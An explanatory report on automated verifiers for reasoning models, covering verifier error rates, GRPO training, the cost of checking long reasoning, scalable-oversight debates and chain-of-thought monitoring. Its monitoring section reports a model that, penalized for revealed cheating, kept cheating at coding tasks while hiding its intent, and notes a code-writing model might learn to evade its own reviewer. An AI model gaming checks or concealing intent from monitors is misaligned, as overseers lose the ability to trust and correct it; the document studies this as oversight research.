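# Automated verifiers for overseeing reasoning models, and how verifier errors limit what more compute can buy

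## Background: what a verifier does and the two errors it can make

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether another model's work is correct. It may be code that compares a final answer with an answer key, a set of tests run on a submitted program, or a language model that reads and assesses a solution. AI developers rely on verifiers because models now produce far more reasoning than people can read. They use the verdicts to choose among many attempts at a problem and to train the model that makes the attempts, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning. An attempt is one complete response by the policy to one problem. A verifier can make two errors: accepting a wrong attempt or rejecting a correct one. How often it makes each error largely determines how much extra computation can help.

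### Reasoning models and scalable oversight

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it gives its answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces 10 to 20 times as much output with extended thinking switched on. Models can learn to write at greater length without being explicitly asked to. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and for following a fixed layout. The model's responses grew steadily longer as it learned to recheck its steps and try alternative routes.

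The same training run shows roughly how long it would take people to read every attempt. Each step covered 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts, so the run's 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million. Attempts were limited to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) at first and 65,536 later. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) puts the ordinary reading time of a 5,000-word short story at 15 to 30 minutes. At that pace, if the average attempt were only 1,000 words long, one person would need 26 to 51 hours to read a single step and 130 to 270 working years to read the whole run. People read mathematics more slowly than fiction, and checking it for errors takes longer still.

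Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems when direct human judgement is not enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) framed it as a problem of limited evaluation time, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The designer would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody has those hours for every training example, so the designer relies on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. A robot can satisfy those signals by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper suggested combining a few evaluations of the true objective with many evaluations of an imperfect proxy, which is roughly how people use automated verifiers today.

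Later definitions focus on ability instead. Bowman and colleagues define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Overseers may therefore lack time, skill, or both. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human review long before the output exceeds what experts could understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. An automated verifier helps with volume. Whether it also helps with skill depends on whether checking the work is easier than doing it, which varies considerably between tasks.

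### Two uses for a verdict

One use of a verifier is to select among a model's solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to each test problem, scored every solution with a verifier, and returned the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection with N equal to 100. It uses test-time compute, which is computation used to answer a problem after training has finished.

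Selection can succeed only if there is a correct attempt to select. Coverage is the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct; Cobbe and colleagues measured it as the share of problems that their model solved at least once in N guesses. If the attempts are independent and each is correct with probability p, then

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a policy solves a problem once in 100 tries on average, its coverage, or chance of producing at least one correct answer, is 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with about 460. Repeated attempts are appealing largely because even a mediocre policy will very probably produce a correct answer given enough tries. The verifier must then identify that answer, and its false positives limit accuracy no matter how many more attempts the policy makes.

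The other use is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy receives a reward when an automated verifier accepts its attempt. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, set the reward at 10 for an answer that passed the check and 0 for any other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses 1 and 0. A wrong verdict in training changes the policy and so can affect every later attempt, whereas in selection it can spoil one answer but leaves the policy unchanged.

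### How one GRPO step turns verdicts into an update

Many RLVR systems do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO gives an attempt credit for doing better than the policy's other attempts at the same problem, so it needs no separate estimate of how hard the problem was.

A step begins with the policy making a group of attempts at one problem (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*). The verifier assigns each attempt a reward. The algorithm then computes the advantage A of each attempt:

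A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes the attempt's tokens more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. When the verifier judges only final results, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the update reinforces a mistake in an accepted attempt as much as the correct steps around it. The algorithm keeps the change small in two ways. It stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its value when the policy made the attempts, and it penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference version of itself. The policy then attempts new problems and the cycle repeats.

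Suppose the verifier accepts 4 of 16 attempts, with a reward of 1 for each accepted attempt and 0 for each rejected one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier accepts only one of the 16, that attempt gets about +3.87 and the others about −0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation thus produces larger advantages on problems that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves, a side effect described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some variants of GRPO drop the division. If all 16 attempts get the same verdict, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update. According to Gupta and Joshi, this is common even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

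The formula uses the verifier's verdict, r, and has no term for whether an attempt is correct. On a hard problem where the verifier accepts one attempt in 16, that attempt gets the large push of +3.87 whether it solved the problem or was accepted by mistake. How much damage such mistakes do over a training run depends heavily on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

### Where trained verifiers and RLVR came from

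Verifiers were used to select among a model's solutions before they were used to train it. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained verifiers on solutions labelled right or wrong by their final answer. Selecting solutions with such a verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of outcome verifier, which judges the result, with a process verifier, which judges each step of the reasoning. The team collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps, and selection with the process verifier solved 78% of a sample of problems from MATH, a harder benchmark, clearly beating the outcome verifier. The study deliberately left out reinforcement learning. *Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR (reinforcement learning with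 verifiable rewards) in late 2024, for training on roughly 30,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. It used an older algorithm, PPO, and acknowledged that others had already done something similar for mathematics alone. GRPO had appeared some months earlier in *DeepSeekMath*, but with rewards from a learned model. In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based checks, because its developers had seen policies exploit learned reward models in large training runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The recipe spread quickly, and *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists RLVR and GRPO-style training among the methods that recur in public reports on Kimi K1.5, Qwen3, Magistral and several other model families.

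### Measuring the two errors

A false positive is a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct attempt that it rejects. False negatives can have simple causes. In an example from Gupta and Joshi, a checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

Whether a verdict is a false positive depends on what "correct" means. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that some solutions reached the right number through faulty reasoning, and their labels counted these as correct. That is fine for someone who only wants the number, but someone who wants valid reasoning should count every such solution as a false positive. An error rate therefore means little until we know what the verdicts were compared with. Ideally, they are compared with a trusted check that everyone agrees to treat as the truth, such as an expensive expert judgement,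 a proof or a much stronger test.

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at each of two problems. A trusted check finds 200 correct attempts at the easier problem and 10 at the harder one. An automated verifier also judges all 2,000 attempts.

| | First problem: correct attempts | First problem: wrong attempts | Harder problem: correct attempts | Harder problem: wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
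| Verifier accepts | 180 | 40 | 9 | about 50 |
| Verifier rejects | 20 | 760 | 1 | about 940 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 10 | 990 |

On the first problem, the verifier accepts 180 of the 200 correct attempts, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.90. It rejects the other 20, so its false negative rate (FNR), which is always 1 minus the TPR, is 0.10. It also accepts 40 of the 800 wrong attempts, called accepted errors, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.05.

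The top row gives the precision, which is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. Here it is 180 out of 220, or 82%.

On the harder problem the verifier accepts 9 correct attempts and about 50 wrong ones, and precision drops to 15%. The verifier did not change. It still catches nine correct attempts in ten and still lets through one wrong attempt in twenty. But there are now 99 wrong attempts for every correct one, and a twentieth of a very large number swamps nine tenths of a small one. If p is the share of the policy's attempts that are correct, then

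precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

An acceptance from this verifier multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by TPR / FPR, which is 18. On the first problem, the odds rise from 1:4 to 18:4. On the harder one, they rise from 1:99 to 18:99. If the policy is right once in 19 attempts, about half of the attempts this verifier accepts are correct. On anything harder, most are wrong. This is a problem because people most want to rely on many attempts and an automated check when problems are hard.

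Youden's index, or J, combines the two rates as TPR minus FPR, which is 0.85 here. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong attempts equally often. When accepted attempts get a reward of 1 and rejected attempts get 0, J is also the average reward of a correct attempt (0.90) minus that of a wrong one (0.05), which is why it appears in the theory of training.

J does not determine precision, though. A verifier with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of zero has the same J of 0.85, and everything it accepts on the harder problem is correct. A verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10 also has that J, but only about 9% of what it accepts on that problem is correct. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is an even worse guide. The verifier in the table is right about 95% of the time on the harder problem, but a program that rejected every attempt would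 be right 99% of the time.

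## Deciding whether checking is cheap enough to oversee long reasoning

The table above leaves out the cost of the 2,000 verdicts. A verifier helps with oversight only if people can afford to run it on most of what the policy produces. Comparing a final answer with an answer key costs almost nothing, but carefully checking 30,000 tokens of reasoning can cost more than half as much as producing them.

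### The argument from cheap checking

Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. On these tasks, a verifier that uses less compute or is less capable than the policy can still judge the policy's work, and people can supervise a system whose work they could not have done themselves. This works only if checking takes less effort than solving and still catches the errors that matter.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any visitor can quickly tell whether the site works. For other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, checking the answer takes about as much work as producing it. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet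 in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

Wei argues that developers can train AI on a task more easily the more it has these five properties:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
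- The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

A check can be trusted only if people agree on what counts as a good answer. The speed of each check and the number that can run in parallel then largely determine how much time and compute oversight takes. Noise means the verifier's two error rates, how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. Ranking answers by quality matters mainly for training, and Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail verdicts over many examples can substitute for it.

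Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. This evidence is limited because, as Wei notes, a hard-to-verify benchmark is unlikely to become popular, so AI has been tested on few hard-to-verify tasks. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by sophisticated guess-and-check, is a more direct illustration. One problem it worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, has all five properties that Wei associates with easy verification.

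People can also make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. With an answer key, checking a competition problem is trivial. With good test cases, nobody has to read a program line by line to see if it works. Much of RLVR depends on this preparation, because the developer prepares the key or tests once and can then check millions of attempts against them. The preparation also limits which errors the verifier can detect. An answer key doesn't help judge the reasoning, and tests cover only the cases someone thought to include.

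### Whether checking is easier in general

Researchers disagree about how often tasks have this gap. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, to this question. On Wentworth's account, Christiano thinks that checking solutions is generally easy, so people can reasonably delegate making AI safe to AI systems. Wentworth thinks people routinely fail to check what they are given. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find it worse than it should be, in ways he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice the flaws when he bought it because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to do better.

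Wentworth gives a more technical example in the discussion under the post. A contractor delivers a large piece of code, and the customer wants to know that it works correctly and has no security holes. Formal verification tools are meant to prove both. But he says that stating the requirements precisely enough for such a tool takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that customers often don't understand their own requirements well enough to state them at all. More computing power would not help, because the verifier has no precise requirements to check the code against.

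Several people objected that Wentworth had misread Christiano. One commenter who shares Christiano's outlook pointed out that "verification is easy" and "verification is easier than generation" are different claims, and that only the latter matters. A buyer may well overlook a flaw in a refrigerator, but that counts against delegation only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaw. Another commenter can tell that a water bottle is watertight but has no idea how to make one. These replies seem right that delegation can be worthwhile even when the check is poor, but they are less helpful when someone needs a particular piece of work to be free of a particular flaw. Wentworth answers that if even one property of an AI system, such as the absence of strategic deception, is both necessary for survival and hard to check, people can't outsource the alignment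 of that system. He still puts a significant probability on outsourcing most alignment work successfully.

In computer science, NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most experts believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this is little evidence that checking is easier than solving for other tasks. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

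Christiano's side replies that a reviewer can send back anything that isn't clearly right. Someone who asks for a program that stops, for example, can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. This rule accepts more false negatives to reduce false positives, and it works well when another attempt takes little effort. It doesn't catch work that looks clearly right but is wrong. A commenter on Wentworth's post considers these the risky cases but expects them to be rare with a good reviewer. Wentworth's side worries that a policy under pressure to get past the reviewer will tend to produce such work.

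Long reasoning is harder to check because a single flaw can spoil an entire solution. If one step in a 300-step solution is wrong, a verifier that reads 30 steps at random will miss it at least 90% of the time, so the verifier has to read every step. Spot checks can still deter fraud, where a fair chance of being caught may be enough, but they cannot establish that a particular proof is correct. Reading every step also gives the verifier more chances to reject a correct solution. If it wrongly objects to one sound step in 1,000, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject about 26% of correct 300-step solutions.

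Checking is much easier if someone else has already located the flaw. Checking the claim that step 147 is wrong may require reading only step 147 and whatever it relies on. Christiano's side makes the same point about software: it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. People could therefore use one AI system to find flaws in another's work and check only the complaints. Some complaints still take a long time to check. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz (2025) recalls several comments on her own code that she thought were wrong until an hour of digging showed her that the reviewer was right. It is also only weak evidence that the work is sound if a critic reports no flaw, because the critic may have missed one.

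In mathematics and much of programming, the problem statement mostly specifies what counts as a good solution, so the objection about unclear requirements is weaker. Hidden flaws are still a problem that gets worse as the reasoning gets longer.

### What a check of long reasoning costs

Claude Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic released in September 2026, costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million tokens written, according to Realtid's *Anthropic ger sig in i priskriget*, a Swedish news report on the launch. Suppose the policy writes a 30,000-token solution at these prices and the same model then checks it. Leaving out the problem statement and any discounts, the costs are:

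| Operation | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the solution | 0 | 30,000 | $0.60 |
| Read it and give a bare verdict | 30,000 | almost none | $0.12 |
| Read it and write a 10,000-token critique | 30,000 | 10,000 | $0.32 |
| Read it and write a 24,000-token critique | 30,000 | 24,000 | $0.60 |

A bare verdict costs a fifth as much as the solution, because reading is five times cheaper than writing. Once the verifier has to reason on paper before deciding, most of the advantage goes. If the solution is L tokens long and the critique C tokens long, then at these prices

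cost of check / cost of solution = 0.2 + C / L

With a 10,000-token critique the ratio is 53%. With a critique four fifths as long as the solution, checking costs as much as solving.

The DeepSeek-R1-Zero training run described earlier produced about 5.3 million attempts. If every attempt were 30,000 tokens long, bare verdicts on all of them would cost about $640,000 at these prices, and critiques about $1.7 million. A developer running its own model would pay less than list price, but the proportions would be similar. Critiques are also slow to write. At 100 tokens a second, a 10,000-token critique takes 100 seconds, much longer than Wei's few seconds.

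The ratio also depends on which model does the checking. Realtid lists Anthropic's more powerful Fable 5.1 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. If Fable 5.1 writes the solution and Opus 5.5 writes the critique, the solution costs $1.50 and the check $0.32, about a fifth as much. If the roles are reversed, the solution costs $0.60 and the check $0.80. Checking is therefore cheap when a weaker model can do it well and expensive when the verifier has to be at least as capable as the policy. Buying several critiques per solution multiplies the cost of checking.

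Some evidence suggests that checking a solution well takes much less work than producing it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI post, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation their code reviewer could use and tested it on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. Their explanation is that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few well-chosen guesses and tests.

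The test set contained only bugs that someone had already noticed, so the result doesn't show how well a low-budget check catches the subtle flaws that worry Wentworth. The reviewer also did worse on code written by models than on code written by people, and its performance on model-written code fell faster as the budget shrank. This matters for oversight because model-written code is the kind of work that people most need to check automatically.

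### What the verifier reads

Checking takes less compute if the verifier has less to read. It can read the final answer alone, a summary of the reasoning, or all of the reasoning.

Checking only the final answer takes the least work and works well if there is an answer key. As Cobbe and colleagues noticed, it also passes correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this happens in a widely used training dataset whose creators had checked only the final answers. Their verifier examined each of 674,000 mathematical solutions eight times and flagged the 53,700 in which it reported an error at least six times. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions and agreed with the verifier on about 88% of them, so roughly 7% of the dataset had the right answer but flawed reasoning. The true figure may be higher, because the experts did not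 look for errors in the solutions that the verifier had passed.

Wu and colleagues built the verifier, OPV (Outcome-based Process Verifier), to judge summaries. Reasoning models write down false starts, repeated calculations and ideas that they later abandon. All of this is expensive to read and can confuse a verifier, which has to work out whether a mistake in the text affected the result or was corrected 50 lines later. OPV handles a solution in two stages:

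1. A summarizer, the language model DeepSeek-V3, rewrites the reasoning as a short series of steps. It keeps the calculations and case distinctions that lead to the answer and drops the detours.
2. The verifier goes through the steps in order and reports the first wrong one, with an explanation, or reports that there is none. It stops at the first error because everything after it rests on a false premise.

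The verifier, OPV, is a 32-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained on more than 40,000 summarized solutions with expert labels. To use the experts' time well, they ran the current version of OPV repeatedly on each unlabelled solution and mostly sent the experts those that got conflicting verdicts. Three experts judged each solution. A "correct" label required all three to agree, and an "incorrect" label required at least two to place the error within two steps of each other. Wu and colleagues then trained OPV on these labels with a reward of −1 for a wrong overall verdict and a positive reward for a right one. The positive reward shrank the further OPV's reported error location was from the real one.

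OPV scored 83.1 on F1 on a test set of 2,202 labelled solutions, without reference answers and taking the majority of eight verdicts, against 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. The results for each difficulty level are more informative because we can work out both error rates from them. On high-school competition problems, OPV accepted 91% of correct solutions and about 9% of flawed ones. On undergraduate problems, it accepted only 72.5% of correct solutions and about 18% of flawed ones. The model that Wu and colleagues started from had accepted 89% of correct undergraduate solutions and about 57% of flawed ones, so expert training made the verifier reject many more flawed solutions but also many more correct ones.

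These figures describe how well OPV judges a summary. The experts also labelled summaries, so if the summarizer silently repaired a flaw in the original reasoning, neither they nor OPV would have detected it. Some summaries also make correct solutions look wrong. Wu and colleagues first tried the summaries that reasoning models write at the end of their working, but these left out crucial steps, and better prompts did not fix them. When they went back to such summaries to save money on the 674,000 solutions, 2 of the 50 that the experts examined were correct solutions with bad summaries.

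Wu and colleagues describe their method as efficient but report no token counts or prices. In the earlier example, suppose Opus 5.5 condenses the 30,000-token solution to 2,000 tokens. Reading the original and writing the summary costs about $0.16. A 10,000-token critique of the summary costs another $0.21, for a total of $0.37, slightly more than a critique of the full text. The summary saves money only if a cheaper model writes it, if it leads to shorter critiques, or if the verifier uses it several times. With eight critiques, summarizing first lowers the total from $2.56 to $1.82. OPV's published scores use eight verdicts per solution, and in their largest selection experiment Wu and colleagues made 64 attempts at each problem and checked each one 64 times. That is 4,096 checks per problem, far more checking than solving even if each check is short.

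Reading the full reasoning avoids the risk of a bad summary and does not require a large model. *LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) splits long reasoning at words such as "So" and "Wait" and uses a small language model to classify whether steps support or contradict one another. A second small network uses the resulting graph of steps to predict whether the final answer is right. On 8,000 solutions, half of them correct, the system averaged 77% accuracy, with 88% on programming problems and 72% on the MATH benchmark. Building the graph took up to three minutes per solution on an older graphics processor.

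Those numbers are less impressive beside a classifier that saw only the length of the reasoning, which averaged 66% to 67%. Jaulmes and Alam report this baseline for two of the three models that wrote the solutions. Much of what a low-compute verifier detects may therefore be signs that the model was struggling, which help predict whether an answer is right but don't show whether the argument is sound. In training, a policy might learn to avoid such signs without getting better at the problems.

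### Rewarding the reasoning text

Errors in the reasoning are often a verifier's best evidence that something is wrong with an answer. But if the policy's reward depends partly on how its reasoning looks to the verifier, the policy may learn to write reasoning that looks good.

OpenAI has treated this as a problem of safety as well as accuracy. Its staff use a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model monitorable to the extent that monitors can reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* calls directly grading the chain of thought one of the clearest risks to monitorability,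 because models may learn to produce misleading reasoning. This had already happened in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating at its programming tasks but stopped revealing its intention there.

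OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading chains of thought in reinforcement learning, but it found that language models acting as graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some training runs for recent models. It presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. A limited amount of accidental grading may therefore do little harm, but this evidence falls far short of showing that developers could safely do it on purpose.

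Models also seem to have little deliberate control over their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) reports on a study that instructed models to control their chain of thought, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models, and most were below 10%. RLVR reduced this ability by more than a factor of ten. These results are reassuring about a model trying to disguise its reasoning on a given occasion, but less so about training, which can change how a model reasons over thousands of updates even if the model can't make the same change on request.

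It is probably safest to hide the reasoning from the verifier that sets the reward and have a separate monitor read it. Showing the reasoning to a verifier that only selects among attempts is less of a concern, because selection doesn't change the policy. For training, the developer can ask the policy to write a separate solution after its reasoning and reward only that solution. This still puts some pressure on the reasoning, because GRPO reinforces every token of an accepted attempt, including those the verifier never saw. Without the reasoning, the verifier also can't tell whether a neat solution came from sound work or from a lucky guess justified afterwards.

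### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's code reviewer shows how these choices work in practice. It examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, and comments on possible bugs. Trębacz and colleagues report that it reviews every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories. They also report that by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day and that over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

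A better measure is how often programmers act on the comments. Within OpenAI, they change the code in response to 52.7% of them. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer is about as effective on AI-written code. The figures are consistent with that, but they cover only the comments the reviewer made, not the bugs it missed.

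Most earlier automated code reviewers saw only the changed lines, so they were fast but could not check how the change affected the rest of the code. OpenAI gave a GPT-5 model access to the whole repository and let it run code. In OpenAI's evaluation, the model then caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further. In OPV, by contrast, the verifier was meant to benefit from reading less. The difference is probably that abandoned lines of reasoning are mostly a distraction, while a bug may be visible only in the rest of the program.

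The team also decided to put precision before recall. Here the two words describe the reviewer's comments: precision is the share of its comments that are right, and recall is the share of real bugs that it reports. In the terms used so far, a false alarm is a false negative, because the reviewer objects to good code, and a missed bug is a false positive. Preferring precision therefore means letting more bad code through in order to bother programmers less often. The team's reason is that people will switch off a noisy tool. They weigh each comment by its expected value:

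value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, a comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The reviewer should make a comment if it has more than about a 27% chance of being right. If a comment would save only 2 minutes, it isn't worth making even when it is certain to be right.

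During training, by contrast, Trębacz and colleagues want a code-writing model's verifiers to catch as many errors as possible, and they accept more false alarms because no programmer has to deal with them. They warn that using one verifier for both purposes risks failure in both. A model trained to satisfy an oversensitive verifier may write overly cautious code that frustrates its users.

The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, which the team acknowledges is a structural weakness. Trębacz warns that the model might therefore learn to write code that gets past its own review. The team has no clean way to measure this and relies on proxies such as the comparison between AI-written and human-written pull requests.

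The other danger is that people trust the reviewer too much. Trębacz says some programmers have already started to rely on it as proof that their code is safe to deploy. So far the company has seen fewer merged changes that later need bug fixes, which suggests the tool is reducing errors overall. But if a reviewer is tuned to flag only high-confidence problems, the absence of a flag is only modest reassurance. Suppose 20% of pull requests contain a serious bug, and the reviewer catches half of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. About 11% of the changes it doesn't flag will contain a serious bug.

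## Choosing a verifier and measuring its errors

The 11% in that example depends on assumed error rates. A developer has to measure the actual rates, because no one can infer them from a verifier's design. The design does suggest which kind of error to expect more often, though Gupta and Joshi conclude that this depends less on the type of verifier than on what exactly it tests and who built it.

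### Answer matchers

An answer matcher finds the final answer in an attempt, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the answer key. It may compare characters, numerical values or simplified algebraic expressions. A wrong answer seldom looks like the right one, so false positives are rare. But there are many ways to write a right answer, and the matcher rejects any that its rules don't cover. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, answer matchers had a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics but accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science, they accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers.

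Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured these errors without asking anyone to judge an answer. The method rewrites an answer from the key in a way that cannot change its meaning, for example by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. If the checker rejects the rewritten answer, that is certainly a false negative. Other rewrites do change the value, for example by adding 1, and if the checker accepts one of these, that is a false positive. Xin applied 43 rewrites to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four configurations of mathematics checkers.

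| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| String normalizer from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% |
| Cascade that compares strings, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (typesetting code), its default | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions only | 53.8% |

The last two rows show the same software with different settings, and the two configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the answers that both judged. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default configuration's failures. It could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. A developer could prevent many of these false negatives by cleaning up the answer's formatting before comparing it.

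The cascade instead crashed on 12.7% of the equivalent answers and judged all the others correctly. A developer who counts crashes as rejections could conclude from the false negative rate that the comparison is too strict, when the fault is in the code that reads the answer. Crashes on wrong answers would also count as correct rejections, which would make the verifier look better than it is.

The cascade also produced false positives. It tolerates a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the key has 10,000. Xin found an average false positive rate of 16.0% on answers that were off by one, but the cascade rejected all of these answers when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them above that point.

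A real model would produce some of these rewrites often and others almost never, so Xin's percentages are not false negative rates for any particular policy. Each checker was also scored only on the formats it is meant to handle, so the four were tested on somewhat different sets. Another 2,000 of the answers were synthetic, but on the real ones alone, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, still a very wide range for programs that people treat as interchangeable.

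### Unit tests

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Since they cover only some inputs, weak tests mostly produce false positives.

HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python problems from 2021, shows how large the effect can be. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which keeps the problems but adds many more test inputs, written by a language model or made by altering existing inputs. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that HumanEval+ adds about 764 tests per problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, the larger set lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. The original tests had accepted all the programs that accounted for this drop.

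Even a longer set of tests can reject correct programs. For MBPP, another collection of Python problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of such programs were wrong.

Competitive programming provides much larger samples, because contest sites have already judged millions of submissions. *CodeContests+* (2025) used 1.72 million of them to measure its tests. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, compared several sets of tests on about 11 million:

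| Set of tests | Average tests per problem | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 96 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| CodeContests+, smallest version | 25 | 85.7% | 14.0% |
| CodeContests+, largest version | 97 | 83.8% | 10.7% |
| HardTests | not reported | 68.1% | 10.8% |
| CodeContests-O | 40 | 89.4% | 9.1% |

Nearly quadrupling the number of tests in CodeContests+ reduced false positives by about a quarter but slightly increased the number of correct programs rejected, because an added test can catch a bug but can also be faulty. HardTests, which concentrates on inputs likely to break a program, rejects almost a third of correct solutions. Some correct programs fail because a problem has several valid outputs and the test accepts only one. When Cai and colleagues replaced exact comparison with a small checking program for each problem, a larger share of correct programs passed, as did a slightly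 larger share of incorrect ones.

GPT-5 wrote the tests for CodeContests-O, then revised them using the failures found by running them on solutions already known to be right or wrong. Those solutions came from the same pool used to measure the final rates, so the rates in the last row probably look somewhat better than they should. Even so, these tests accept wrong programs at nearly twice the example verifier's FPR of 0.05.

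Tests can also err mainly by rejecting correct solutions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model wrote new tests to repair weak ones, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective, rejecting even the reference solution.

### Formal proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and their proofs so precisely that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from Lean's axioms, so nobody needs to read the proof to confirm it.

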